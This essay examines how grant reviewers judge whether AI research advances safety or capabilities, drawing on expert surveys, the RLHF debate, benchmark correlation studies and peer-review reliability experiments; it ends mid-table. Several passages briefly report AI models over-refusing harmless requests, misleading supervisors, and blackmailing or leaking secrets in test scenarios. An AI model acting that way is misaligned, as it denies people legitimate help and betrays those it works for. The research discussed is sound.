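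Professional groups also differed on the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated. On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Across the whole sample, answers on whether we can always switch off a badly behaved AI had a standard deviation of 1.32, compared with about 1.41 if everyone had picked one of the five answers at random.

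Beliefs in the same cluster can be only weakly related. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The safety researchers' reported averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship programme. I expect a larger sample would still show a gap between the groups, but its size could be quite different.

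Field's results don't show whether any two experts would agree about a proposal, but they suggest that a panel of academics and safety researchers would start with different values of λ. Some reviewers might also struggle to estimate B. Of the experts surveyed, 58% had never heard of scalable oversight or knew only the name. Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems at tasks that are hard for people to judge, and a safety funder could easily receive several proposals about it.

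AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, came closer to asking about side effects in its survey of about 125 alignment researchers. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, respondents generally rejected the statement that people should not do alignment research with "some probability of advancing capabilities". This is a weak test of agreement, since almost any useful research has some probability of advancing capabilities. Someone who would accept only a 2% chance of a large side effect and someone who would accept a 50% chance could both reject the statement.

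These researchers expected their colleagues in the alignment community to see safety and capabilities work as incompatible, but they mostly didn't. The researchers were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising, however. A reviewer might therefore know roughly what the rest of a panel thinks of a topic and still misjudge how much they mind side effects. About 60% of the respondents had worked in the field for less than two years, so a panel of senior researchers might do better.

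### Training on human feedback

Experts can also reach opposite verdicts on the same finished work. The best documented case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model then learns to give answers that the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought it would help with safety. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

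Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended this work two months after the release. He argued that safety researchers need to get basic methods working before they can make much progress on harder problems, such as models that learn to mislead the people supervising them. Several more ambitious safety proposals use the same components. On capabilities, he thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF by the time it mattered commercially. His "wild" guess was that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

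One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that had attracted much less attention. ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and the critic compared its effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano found this implausible. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. People would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4.

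Some of this was a misunderstanding. The critic meant $10 billion out of a worldwide total of $200–500 billion, or 2–5%, which Christiano readily accepted. Christiano then guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because more of the new money would go directly towards AGI and partly because there was some chance that the race had become much worse. The midpoints of their estimates differed by about a factor of five. That gap is still large, but it is much smaller than it first seemed, and they discovered this only by putting numbers on their claims.

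Several separate disagreements remained.

| Disagreement | In defence of RLHF research | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: how much RLHF improves a product | Training on good example conversations works nearly as well | Good examples are hard to produce, and RLHF gives finer control |
| Fact: why ChatGPT succeeded | It was free, public and easy to use | RLHF made it good enough to sell |
| Counterfactual: who else would have done it | Others at OpenAI, or another company, once it was worth money | No unconnected company had done so by the time of ChatGPT |
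| B: how much it helps safety | Later safety methods build on it | It hides problems, or belongs to an approach that can't work |
| λ: how bad acceleration is | A week costs little and could even help | More companies in a race are harder to regulate |

Researchers could settle much of the first disagreement by training copies of one model in both ways and comparing the results. Microsoft seemed to run a rough version of this experiment in February 2023, when its Bing chatbot behaved aggressively towards users. The critic relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained the chatbot without RLHF, and concluded that the alternatives couldn't produce a viable product. Others replied that Microsoft might have trained it badly, and that its web search made the comparison with ChatGPT unfair.

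It is harder to judge what would have happened without a given piece of research. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture replied to Christiano. It argued that before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they had little commercial pressure to look for improvements, so an idea that seemed obvious could still go unused for years. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning. A small circle of people who experimented with the text game AI Dungeon knew about it for a few years before it spread. Conjecture also warned that if every alignment researcher dismissed their own contribution as small, the contributions would add up.

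The side effects of separate grants might add up, but reviewers can't simply sum them. If 100 people each brought AGI forward by three days, and no one would have replaced any of them, the total would be 300 days. The total would be much lower if most of them were working on ideas that others in the group would soon have had.

I am less convinced by Conjecture's claim that small early gains matter more because progress is exponential. Suppose capability doubles every year and AGI is ten doublings away. A one-off gain of 1% brings AGI forward by log₂(1.01) = 0.014 years, or about five days, whether it happens now or in the ninth year. The absolute gap in capability grows over time, as Conjecture's graph illustrates, but the effect on the arrival date stays the same. However, if the gain attracts investment, it could also speed up later progress. If growth becomes 2% faster, AGI arrives in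 10/1.02 = 9.8 years, about ten weeks early. A reviewer therefore needs to judge whether a project would make a one-off improvement or cause lasting growth in investment, which is hard to tell from a description of a method.

UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, faster growth than any earlier consumer app. AI companies then invested heavily in chatbots, and most of them trained their models on preferences in some form, so it is hard to argue that RLHF remained commercially unimportant for long. But when critics cite this wide adoption as evidence that RLHF was valuable, Christiano can reply that something so valuable was bound to be found. Once OpenAI had published the method and demonstrated that it worked, no one could observe how long its competitors would have taken without that help.

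Chatbot sales cannot settle λ either. Christiano thought most effective safety work would happen when researchers had systems much closer to being dangerous. He also worried about an overhang, in which people underestimate what AI can do for years and then catch up abruptly. On that view, it does little harm if the public realizes sooner what AI can do. Conjecture replied that removing an overhang just means discovering capabilities sooner.

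Even a method's main advocate can misjudge its benefits. Christiano expected more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, to start working on fairly small models. He later said the models needed to be about 100 times larger than he had thought. He considered this part of the best argument against the value of his early work, since safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on other approaches in the meantime. A panel in 2017 would probably have relied heavily on his judgment.

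### Whether the labels suit research at all

Another alignment researcher, writing after the RLHF dispute, concluded that "alignment" and "capabilities" are terms for describing AI systems and don't work well as labels for research. An important discovery often has uses that no one foresaw. Researchers who agree on its uses may still disagree about which are good, because they expect different things to go wrong with AI.

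This researcher proposed judging projects by two other properties. One is whether a project focuses on a model's worst behaviour or its average performance, and the other is whether it tries to understand what goes on inside the model or only to change what it does. The project on purchasing agents that reread their plans would do poorly on both, since the team wants fewer mistakes on average and has no plan to find out why they happen. A project to identify the internal signs that an agent is about to make a fraudulent payment would do well on both.

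These properties are more practical than a forecast of effects because reviewers can look for them in a proposal. But the researcher admitted that deciding where each field belongs is subjective. Understanding how models work could also help companies build better ones. For example, the researcher said that most scientific work on optimisers, the algorithms that train neural networks, will probably be used to design better optimisers.

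One reply proposed judging research by its stated goals instead. In the argument about motives that followed, one participant said that a well-known researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks had done more than almost anyone to benefit alignment. Another called the same person's work "approximately irrelevant to alignment". They had years of published results to go on, so a better forecast of what the research would find would not have resolved their disagreement.

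A definition of "capabilities" can also be too broad to separate the two kinds of research. In the forum discussion *Alignment and capabilities*, one contributor pointed out that if "capabilities" means anything that makes AI more useful to a person or company, alignment research is a small part of capabilities research. A panel using this definition would flag every alignment proposal as capabilities research.

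Reviewers could instead drop the safety and capabilities labels and estimate a project's effect on each risk separately. Scalable oversight, for example, could make AI systems less likely to pursue the wrong goals but also more profitable, which could bring forward misuse or an arms race. Separate estimates would help reviewers explain their disagreements, but each reviewer would have to make more forecasts, and funders would still have to weigh the risks against one another.

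### When a good ratio is not enough

One alignment researcher uses a toy model to argue that a favourable ratio of safety to capability progress is usually not enough, because some safety work must be done in sequence. In the model, aligning AGI requires 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each require 25 years of sequential work. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it forward by two years leaves only 24 years, which makes success impossible even if the project also completes all 900 years of parallel work.

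The model is useful, but its conclusion depends heavily on when AGI would arrive. If AGI is 40 years away, there is enough time to finish the 25-year pieces even after losing two years. If it is ten years away, they can't be finished anyway, so the model gives no reason to mind an acceleration. Losing two years is fatal only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. A reviewer who thought every date in the next 50 years equally likely would put the chance of that at 2/50, or 4%. For a grant that brings AGI forward by two days, the chance would be about 0.01%. Reviewers could calculate λ this way, but those with different forecasts would get very different values. Partly finished theories are probably worth something too, so the harm would be spread over many more dates.

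In reply to the objection that many more talented people will work on safety once AI is visibly dangerous, the researcher argues that a larger workforce can't speed up the sequential part of the work, where one generation may have to develop the concepts the next needs to see the problem clearly. Christiano, however, believes that most useful safety work depends on having more advanced systems. If he is right, the early years are worth less than the toy model assumes.

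Another objection is that these arguments are too vague to constrain anyone. Most of the ways a project could help alignment haven't happened yet, so anyone who wants to justify their own work can always conclude that it is worthwhile. The same problem affects the researcher's view that theoretical work is a better bet than most. Theory may well be more sequential and slower for mainstream engineers to exploit, but an unusual idea that does advance capabilities could do so by years, because no one else was about to have it. The researcher acknowledged this risk and advised people doing either kind of work to be careful about what they publish.

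### What grantmakers think of their own record

In 2023 a potential donor said they would have given $300,000–400,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund if they hadn't worried that AI safety was a front for advancing capabilities. Several fund managers replied, including one who evaluated many of the fund's AI safety grants. This manager argued that the community's largest past contributions to capabilities had come overwhelmingly from people trying to improve capabilities. GPT-3, for example, was not a by-product of alignment research. The only exception the manager could think of was some of the applied work on RLHF.

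The manager also guessed that research aimed at a goal is perhaps ten times as effective at reaching it as research that contributes by accident. If so, ten safety researchers would advance capabilities about as much as one capabilities researcher. Side effects would then be a fairly small problem for most grants, and a proposal's stated aims would be a better guide to its effects than the RLHF dispute suggests. However, the manager excluded foundational research, where unexpected uses are most likely.

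Another manager agreed about direct capabilities work but said the people who did it often had some safety justification. Some had founded AI companies because they were worried about AI. Their plans would have been better evidence than their motives of whether their work was safety research.

Grants can also affect capabilities through people's careers. Some LTFF grantees go on to work at AI companies, which critics of those companies count as a harm. The manager who distinguished between targeted and accidental progress thought the fund's lack of money was probably making this worse, because researchers who couldn't get independent funding were applying to the companies. A colleague expected this to change if the fund had enough money to train more newcomers. A reviewer who considered only the proposed research would miss both effects.

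One manager doubted that anyone could be more than about 60–70% confident that a given project would be good for the long-term future, but stressed that these figures were not firm. Under simple assumptions, a fund could still do well at those odds. If each of 100 independent grants has a 60% chance of producing +1 and a 40% chance of producing −1, the expected total is +20 and the chance of a negative total is about 2%. But the manager warned that grants tend to rely on the same views about AI, so many could fail together. If all 100 depended on one assumption with a 60% chance of being true, the chance of a negative total would be 40%.

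Experience might improve these judgments if managers could learn which grants turned out badly. The same manager said the fund hadn't tracked its harmful grants very well and couldn't yet list its ten worst, although it was working on this.

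## A measurement test: safety benchmarks and general capability

Experts who disagree about whether research is safety or capabilities rarely have data that could settle the matter. Researchers can test part of the question, though, by running the same AI models through many benchmarks, some meant to test safety and others general capability. If more capable models nearly always do better on a safety benchmark, a team can raise its score just by building a more capable model, so a higher score is weak evidence that the team has done safety research.

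In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked dozens of safety benchmarks for safetywashing, which means presenting capability progress as safety progress, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. They suggested that it happens because people assume anything a safety team publishes is safety research, because companies want to look responsible, and because applicants describe their work in terms that appeal to grantmakers. They didn't measure how common each of these causes is.

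### How the test works

Suppose five models take two capability benchmarks, in maths and reading, and two safety benchmarks. The first safety benchmark is a quiz on common myths, and the second measures how often a model resists attempts to trick it into misbehaving.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Myths quiz | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | −2.12 | 30 | 60 |
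| B | 40 | 65 | 0 | 45 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 55 | −0.35 | 50 | 65 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 0.35 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 2.12 | 80 | 55 |

The capability score comes from the maths and reading results. Subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation puts them on a common scale. Maths has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, so B's 40 becomes −0.5. Reading has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, so B's 65 becomes +0.5.

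Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across the models. When there are two benchmarks and their scores rise together, the weights are always equal, at about 0.707 each. B's capability score is therefore 0.707 × (−0.5 + 0.5) = 0, and E's is 0.707 × (1.5 + 1.5) = 2.12.

The last step is to compare the order of the models by capability score with their order on each safety benchmark. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are opposite. With n models and no ties,

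ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On the myths quiz only B and C swap places, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On attacks resisted, Σd² = 22 and ρ = −0.1. The quiz mostly tracks capability, and resistance to attacks doesn't.

Ren and colleagues used 12 capability benchmarks. They analysed 26 chat models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, separately from 27 base models, which had received only the broad initial training. The main component accounted for about 71% of the variation in capability results among chat models and 78% among base models. Where necessary, they reversed a safety benchmark's scores so that higher always meant safer.

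They counted a correlation below 40% (0.4) as low. Pairs of capability benchmarks in their chat-model data had an average correlation of 67.5%. The 40% cutoff is a convention, and 26 models are too few to place many benchmarks confidently above or below it. If the models were independent, an observed correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to nearly 70%. The uncertainty is probably greater than that, because eight of the 26 models belong to the Qwen1.5 family.

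### Results by area

These are some of the results for chat models. Calibration is compared with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rather than with the capability score.

| Area | Benchmark or measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench, quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena, users' votes between two models | 62.1% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
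| Scalable oversight | GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Ethics | ETHICS, recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| | MACHIAVELLI, behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ, questions with a clear answer | 76.8% |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| | Discrim-Eval, decisions about people | 33.2% |
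| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
| | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Robustness | ANLI, deliberately difficult language questions | 81.5% |
| | Resisting jailbreak prompts written by people | −31.4% |
| Misuse | WMDP, lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. How closely a benchmark is tied to capability can vary as much within an area of safety research as between areas. For example, more capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but behaved somewhat worse in the text games. They were also better at language questions designed to fool them, but no better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get past a model's safeguards.

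The two calibration measures can give different results for the same models. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and always states 60% confidence, while another answers 90% correctly and always states 90% confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated, with an RMS calibration error of zero. A simple Brier score averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first model gets 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 and the second gets 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, where lower is better. The second model scores better because it answers more questions correctly, so a team that reported only the Brier score could present a more accurate model as a better calibrated one.

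A safety benchmark with a strong negative correlation is also closely tied to capability. WMDP's correlation is −87.5% because more capable models tend to know more that could help someone build a weapon. A company can't improve its score just by making its model smarter, so the benchmark is a poor tool for safetywashing. But a team could get an excellent score by making its model worse at everything.

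The figures also depend on which models are in the sample. On ambiguous BBQ questions the correlation was −37.3% for chat models and +30.8% for base models. Reviewers therefore can't look up whether a topic such as bias is "really" capabilities.

### Did the arguments fail to predict the results?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues also wrote that "intuitive arguments are a poor predictor of empirical correlations", and that it is difficult to tell in advance which benchmarks will correlate little with general capability. This broader claim matters more for panels because they have to judge work before there are any scores. If it is true, reasoning about a proposal may not help reviewers classify it.

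But the study didn't collect any forecasts. For most areas, it set out arguments for and against working on the problem and then reported the correlations. Dan Hendrycks, who had the idea for the paper and made the major decisions about its framing, wrote the arguments. Nobody rated how convincing they were or used them to predict the correlations. Many of them didn't concern the correlation, so the benchmark results couldn't show whether they were right. One argument against robustness research, for instance, was that malicious users are a distraction because nobody can control advanced AI anyway.

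Some arguments matched the measured correlations. One side of the debate about truthfulness held that it is another word for accuracy, and its correlation with general capability was 81.2%. For misuse, Ren and colleagues skipped the arguments because they thought the correlation was "obviously" negative, and it did turn out to be negative.

Hendrycks and Mazeika, who co-wrote *Safetywashing*, had made a few predictions in 2022 that can be compared with its results. They had warned about two goals, users' preferences and truthfulness, and the benchmarks for both turned out to correlate strongly with capability. They recommended calibration as a safer choice, which was right by one measure and wrong by the other. They also suggested that models could learn lasting human values, such as moral principles, instead of users' preferences about tasks, but the ETHICS benchmark, which tests knowledge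 of such principles, had a correlation of 82.2%. Two successes, one mixed result and one apparent failure, from two unusually well-informed people who gave no probabilities, are too little to estimate anyone's accuracy, but they don't suggest that verbal reasoning is useless.

The results are good evidence against judging whole research areas at once. Robustness benchmarks' correlations with general capability ranged from 81.5% to below zero, so any argument that robustness is, or isn't, a form of capability must be wrong about some benchmarks. A reviewer who read the test questions and knew the scoring rule might judge a benchmark much more accurately than one who reasoned only about its area.

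Funders could test fairly cheaply whether reviewers can tell which safety benchmarks track general capability. They could give reviewers descriptions of 40 safety benchmarks, half of them strongly correlated with capability, and ask which half each belongs to. Someone who guessed at random would get 26 or more right only about 4% of the time. Showing some reviewers sample questions as well would test whether a closer look helps. Until someone runs such a test, *Safetywashing* is a reason to ask for measurements, but it doesn't show that panels do no better than chance.

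### Newer models and agents

The 2024 figures describe models that are now far behind the frontier. The closest thing to a replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), in which Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for analysis. They compared benchmarks in pairs instead of computing one capability score. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety test, but the average gap was only 0.04, or 0.06 among models released from October 2024 onwards.

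Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) were an exception, and were linked mainly to each other. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42. A project that improves refusal can therefore pass a check for capability side effects even if it only makes the model refuse more requests, harmful and harmless alike.

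Desai and colleagues also tested whether two bias benchmarks were mislabelled. They suspected from earlier statistical work that accuracy on BBQ measures reasoning more than bias, and from their own correlations that DecodingTrust-Fair was closer to a knowledge test. The data supported both suspicions, but the second was hardly a prediction because it came from the same data. In DecodingTrust-Fair, a model must predict from personal details whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may show larger gaps between groups and so get a worse fairness score. An expert who read the questions could plausibly have spotted this in advance.

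Answer format may explain part of the link between safety and capability scores. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade free-form answers resembled one another more than benchmarks that claimed to measure the same thing did. The capability benchmarks in *Safetywashing* mostly have fixed answers, so a safety test with fixed answers might correlate with them partly for that reason. Format can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench uses language models as graders and still had a 78.7% correlation with capability scores.

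Results for AI agents are less stable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four agent-safety benchmarks using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, models read records of what agents did and label them safe or unsafe. The share of safe records that a model labelled correctly correlated with MMLU at 0.85 across the first nine models, but at only 0.16 across 20. R-Judge's official score, which also gives credit for catching unsafe records, correlated with MMLU at 0.76 across the same 20. The official score is also flawed because a program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

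Capability can also make safety worse. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) noted early signs from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Capability correlated at −0.44 with good behaviour across 21 models, but the correlation shrank to −0.16 when they expanded the sample to 40. Among models with similar capability scores, safety also differed by developer, so developers' choices probably matter a good deal.

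### From benchmarks to proposals

A benchmark's correlation with general capability is calculated across different models, often of very different sizes, while a project usually changes one model. Even a precise correlation therefore would not show how a project will affect capabilities. Suppose a team raises the myths quiz score of model C, from the invented example, from 50 to 60 with no change in maths or reading. This is pure safety progress, even though the quiz has a correlation of 0.9. Another team could teach model C to resist more attacks by training it to reason better about everything. The benchmark for resisting attacks has a correlation near zero, but this method could have large capability side effects.

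Ren and colleagues considered a rule that researchers should test safety methods on a fixed model. They doubted that researchers would keep to it, because researchers had dropped similar rules once a benchmark became popular. This worry is fair for the field as a whole, but a funder can make such a test a condition of a particular grant.

Many proposals have no suitable benchmark. *Safetywashing* left out transparency, anomaly detection and backdoors in models because these areas lacked well-established benchmarks. Where benchmarks do exist, they may be poor measures of real-world harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks defined in advance and 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates. A model's pass rate can also improve for reasons that have little to do with what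 it knows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions that Desai and colleagues sampled, and they scored each refusal as a wrong answer.

A problem that shrinks as models improve may still deserve money. Ren and colleagues advised safety researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve. This is sensible if the improvement comes soon enough and goes far enough, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how soon or how far. If five models made dangerous mistakes in 50%, 49%, 48%, 47% and 46% of cases, and the more capable ones always made fewer, the correlation would be 100% even though the best model would still be unsafe.

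Their case against scalable oversight has a different weakness, which is that it relies on how well models do alone. They pointed out that GPQA, which researchers use in this area, correlates strongly with capability, and concluded that many methods in the area are repackaged capabilities work. But GPQA's creators wanted difficult questions for experiments on how people can get reliable answers from systems that know more than they do. These experiments measure how often the person reaches the right answer. Some of the methods may well be capabilities work, but reviewers would have to look at the experiments to find out.

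### What a funder could ask applicants to measure

Hendrycks and Mazeika offered a plot that suits individual projects better, with general capability on the horizontal axis and a safety measure on the vertical axis. A method that improves only safety moves a model straight up, while one that improves both moves it up and to the right.

In their real example, they plotted image-recognition models by accuracy and by skill at anomaly detection (noticing unusual inputs). More accurate models were generally better at detecting anomalies, so ordinary models formed a rising trend. A method that only increased accuracy kept models on the trend, but other methods lifted them above it, which is evidence of safety progress beyond what greater capability alone would have brought.

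A panel could apply this test to the proposal for purchasing agents that reread their plans. Suppose the 40% fall in costly errors was from 10 to 6 per 1,000 purchases. If ordinary agents that complete as many purchases make 9, the project is above the trend, and rereading accounts for three of the four errors avoided. But purchase completion has also risen 12 points, and reviewers still have to decide how much harm that does.

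A funder could ask applicants who have a pilot for four things:

- scores for the same model before and after the change, on the safety measure and on at least two general benchmarks from outside the project's own domain;
- scores for several ordinary models of varying capability, to establish the trend;
- results on every reasonable version of the safety measure, chosen before the experiment, so that nobody can report the Brier score and leave out the calibration error;
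- the result of a deliberate attempt to use the method to improve general capability.

The last request follows from Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to measure whether a method *can* be used to increase capability. A team that only wants safer agents may never try to use its method that way, but an AI company that reads the paper might. The second request needn't take much work. Desai and colleagues have published their models' outputs and scores, and suggest that the creators of a new benchmark run it on a subset of the same models.

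Applicants without a pilot could fill in a questionnaire that Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote for researchers. Its questions cover how the work might speed up general capabilities, whether it advances tasks that usually count as capabilities research, and whether people's performance on the skill in question correlates with their general cognitive ability. The answers would give reviewers specific claims to challenge, but they would be verbal arguments from people who want the grant. For a large project, the funder could instead agree on the measurements beforehand, pay for a short pilot, and decide about the remaining money after seeing the scores.

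## Experiments that review the same work twice

Most proposals have no finished method to measure, so funders still have to rely on reviewers' judgments. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested how much those judgments depend on the reviewers by having a second set of reviewers judge the same grant proposals. They have done the same with machine learning papers since 2014. Nearly all of these reviewers were judging quality rather than sorting safety research from capabilities research. But the machine learning reviewers work in the same field as many reviewers of AI safety proposals.

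### Grant proposals

In an early experiment, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon took 150 proposals that NSF had recently decided on, 25 funded and 25 unfunded in each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. New reviewers, about four per proposal, rated them under the supervision of a National Academy of Sciences committee. In 1981 the researchers reported that the new ratings would have reversed NSF's decision in 25% of cases. Deciding by coin toss would have reversed 50%, so they concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on the proposal and its applicant and about half on luck.

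Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought this made the results sound more dramatic than they were. The second set of reviewers made no decisions. Cole and his colleagues ranked the 50 proposals in each field by average rating and counted a reversal when a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. NSF's staff had also read the reviewers' comments, and in economics they had consulted a panel that the experiment left out.

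Harnad added that the reversals contained no information beyond the correlations between the two sets of average ratings, which were 0.60, 0.66 and 0.62. This seems right, because if ratings follow a bell curve, correlations of that size mean the two sets would fall on opposite sides of the midpoint for about 27–30% of proposals. Reversing a quarter of decisions therefore reflects roughly the same amount of agreement as a correlation above 0.6, although it sounds worse.

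Experiments with NIH proposals have found much less agreement. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used data from 412 scientists who each reviewed three of 48 proposals, so each proposal had about 26 independent reviews. NIH had funded half of the proposals at the first attempt. The rest were the original, unsuccessful versions of proposals that it funded after revision.

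From these scores, Forscher and colleagues estimated that the average of three reviewers' ratings of overall impact would have a reliability of 0.2, meaning that only a fifth of the variation in such averages would come from differences between the proposals. Reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. The figures for groups of three and 12 are projected from the individual scores the reviewers gave, and the reviewers never met to discuss the proposals as an NIH panel would.

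Agreement also depended on what reviewers were rating. They were most consistent about the investigator, for which three reviewers would reach a reliability of about 0.3. Reaching 0.5 for significance would take 17 to 21 reviewers. Forscher and colleagues suggested that the investigator is easier to judge because reviewers can count past grants and publications, but warned that such shortcuts can be reliable without being valid.

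Elizabeth Pier and colleagues at UW–Madison found no agreement among reviewers in a 2018 mock NIH review. Forty-three scientists rated 25 applications that NIH had funded, and two ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of different ones. The estimated reliability of a single review was 0, with a 95% confidence interval that reached 0.14. The reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

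Funders' ordinary records show higher reliability than these experiments. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and used 89,284 in their main analysis. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders. Each application had about three to five reviews, and their average had an estimated reliability of 0.50 to 0.65.

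A reliability of 0.5 can still leave many funding decisions open to chance. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes how Nicholas Graves and colleagues tested this in 2011 with 2,705 Australian applications, of which 620 had won funding. They repeatedly drew new sets of scores from the reviewers' original scores and checked which applications would have won each time. Of the funded applications, 59% lost in at least one draw, and only 9% of all applications won in every draw.

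No second panel met, so these outcomes are simulated from real scores. "Sometimes" covers a wide range, because an application that lost one draw in a hundred counts the same as one that lost half of them. An earlier study that Wang cites found that the top-ranked project in one competition would have missed the cutoff between 9% and 35% of the time, depending on which pair of reviewers it got.

### Two committees for the same papers

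NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice run a more direct test. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the conference, gave about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees made different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%.

The organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that two committees considered 882 papers and disagreed about whether to accept 203 of them, or 23.0%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%, so kappa is about 0.34. These are observed decisions by complete committees, each with its own reviewers, discussions and replies from authors.

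The 23% disagreement rate understates the role of chance in acceptances. The second committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the first had accepted, but accepted only 14.9% of those the first had rejected. Accepted papers were much rarer, so the same 203 disagreements are a larger share of them.

The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One chose 29 for its two highest categories and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues caution that picking highlights may be more subjective than scoring papers. The low overlap is still a concern for very selective funders, such as the AI Security Institute programme that funded fewer than 7% of applications.

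Many of the split decisions were close calls. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers involved, 48% of responses described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement. The disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if decisions that the committees marked as nearly going the other way count as agreement. In other cases, one committee found a serious flaw that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions.

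The experiment had one flaw that could have increased disagreement. Authors knew that two committees were reviewing their paper, and some replied in detail only to the one that seemed more favourable.

Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to estimate how much of the variance in the 2014 scores came from different sources. They attributed 1.28 to views that a paper's reviewers share, 0.24 to reviewers who are generally harsh or generous, and 1.27 to opinions particular to one reviewer and one paper. After correcting for harshness, about half of the remaining variance is personal opinion. In a simulation based on these estimates, two committees with three reviewers per paper agreed on about 63% of the papers they accepted. The real committees agreed on about 50%, but they accepted so few papers that the difference could be chance.

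Another simulation, in *The Review Lottery* (2026), came closer to the 2021 result. It used scores from ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, to simulate two committees with three reviewers per paper. The committees disagreed at almost exactly the 23.0% rate that NeurIPS had observed. This is some evidence that simulations from ordinary scores can substitute for a second committee, at least for quality decisions.

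### Less distinct papers at ICLR

ICLR publishes its reviews, so researchers can measure agreement among its reviewers without running an experiment. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, examined first-round ratings for five years of the conference. Their figures for the 2027 conference come from papers that were under review in November 2026.

| Conference | Papers reviewed | Correlation of two recorded ratings (observed) | Correlation of two readings (model estimate) | Top-tenth papers rejected (simulated) |
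|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.245 | 0.27 | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.204 | 0.23 | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.193 | 0.22 | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | – | 0.20 | 17% |
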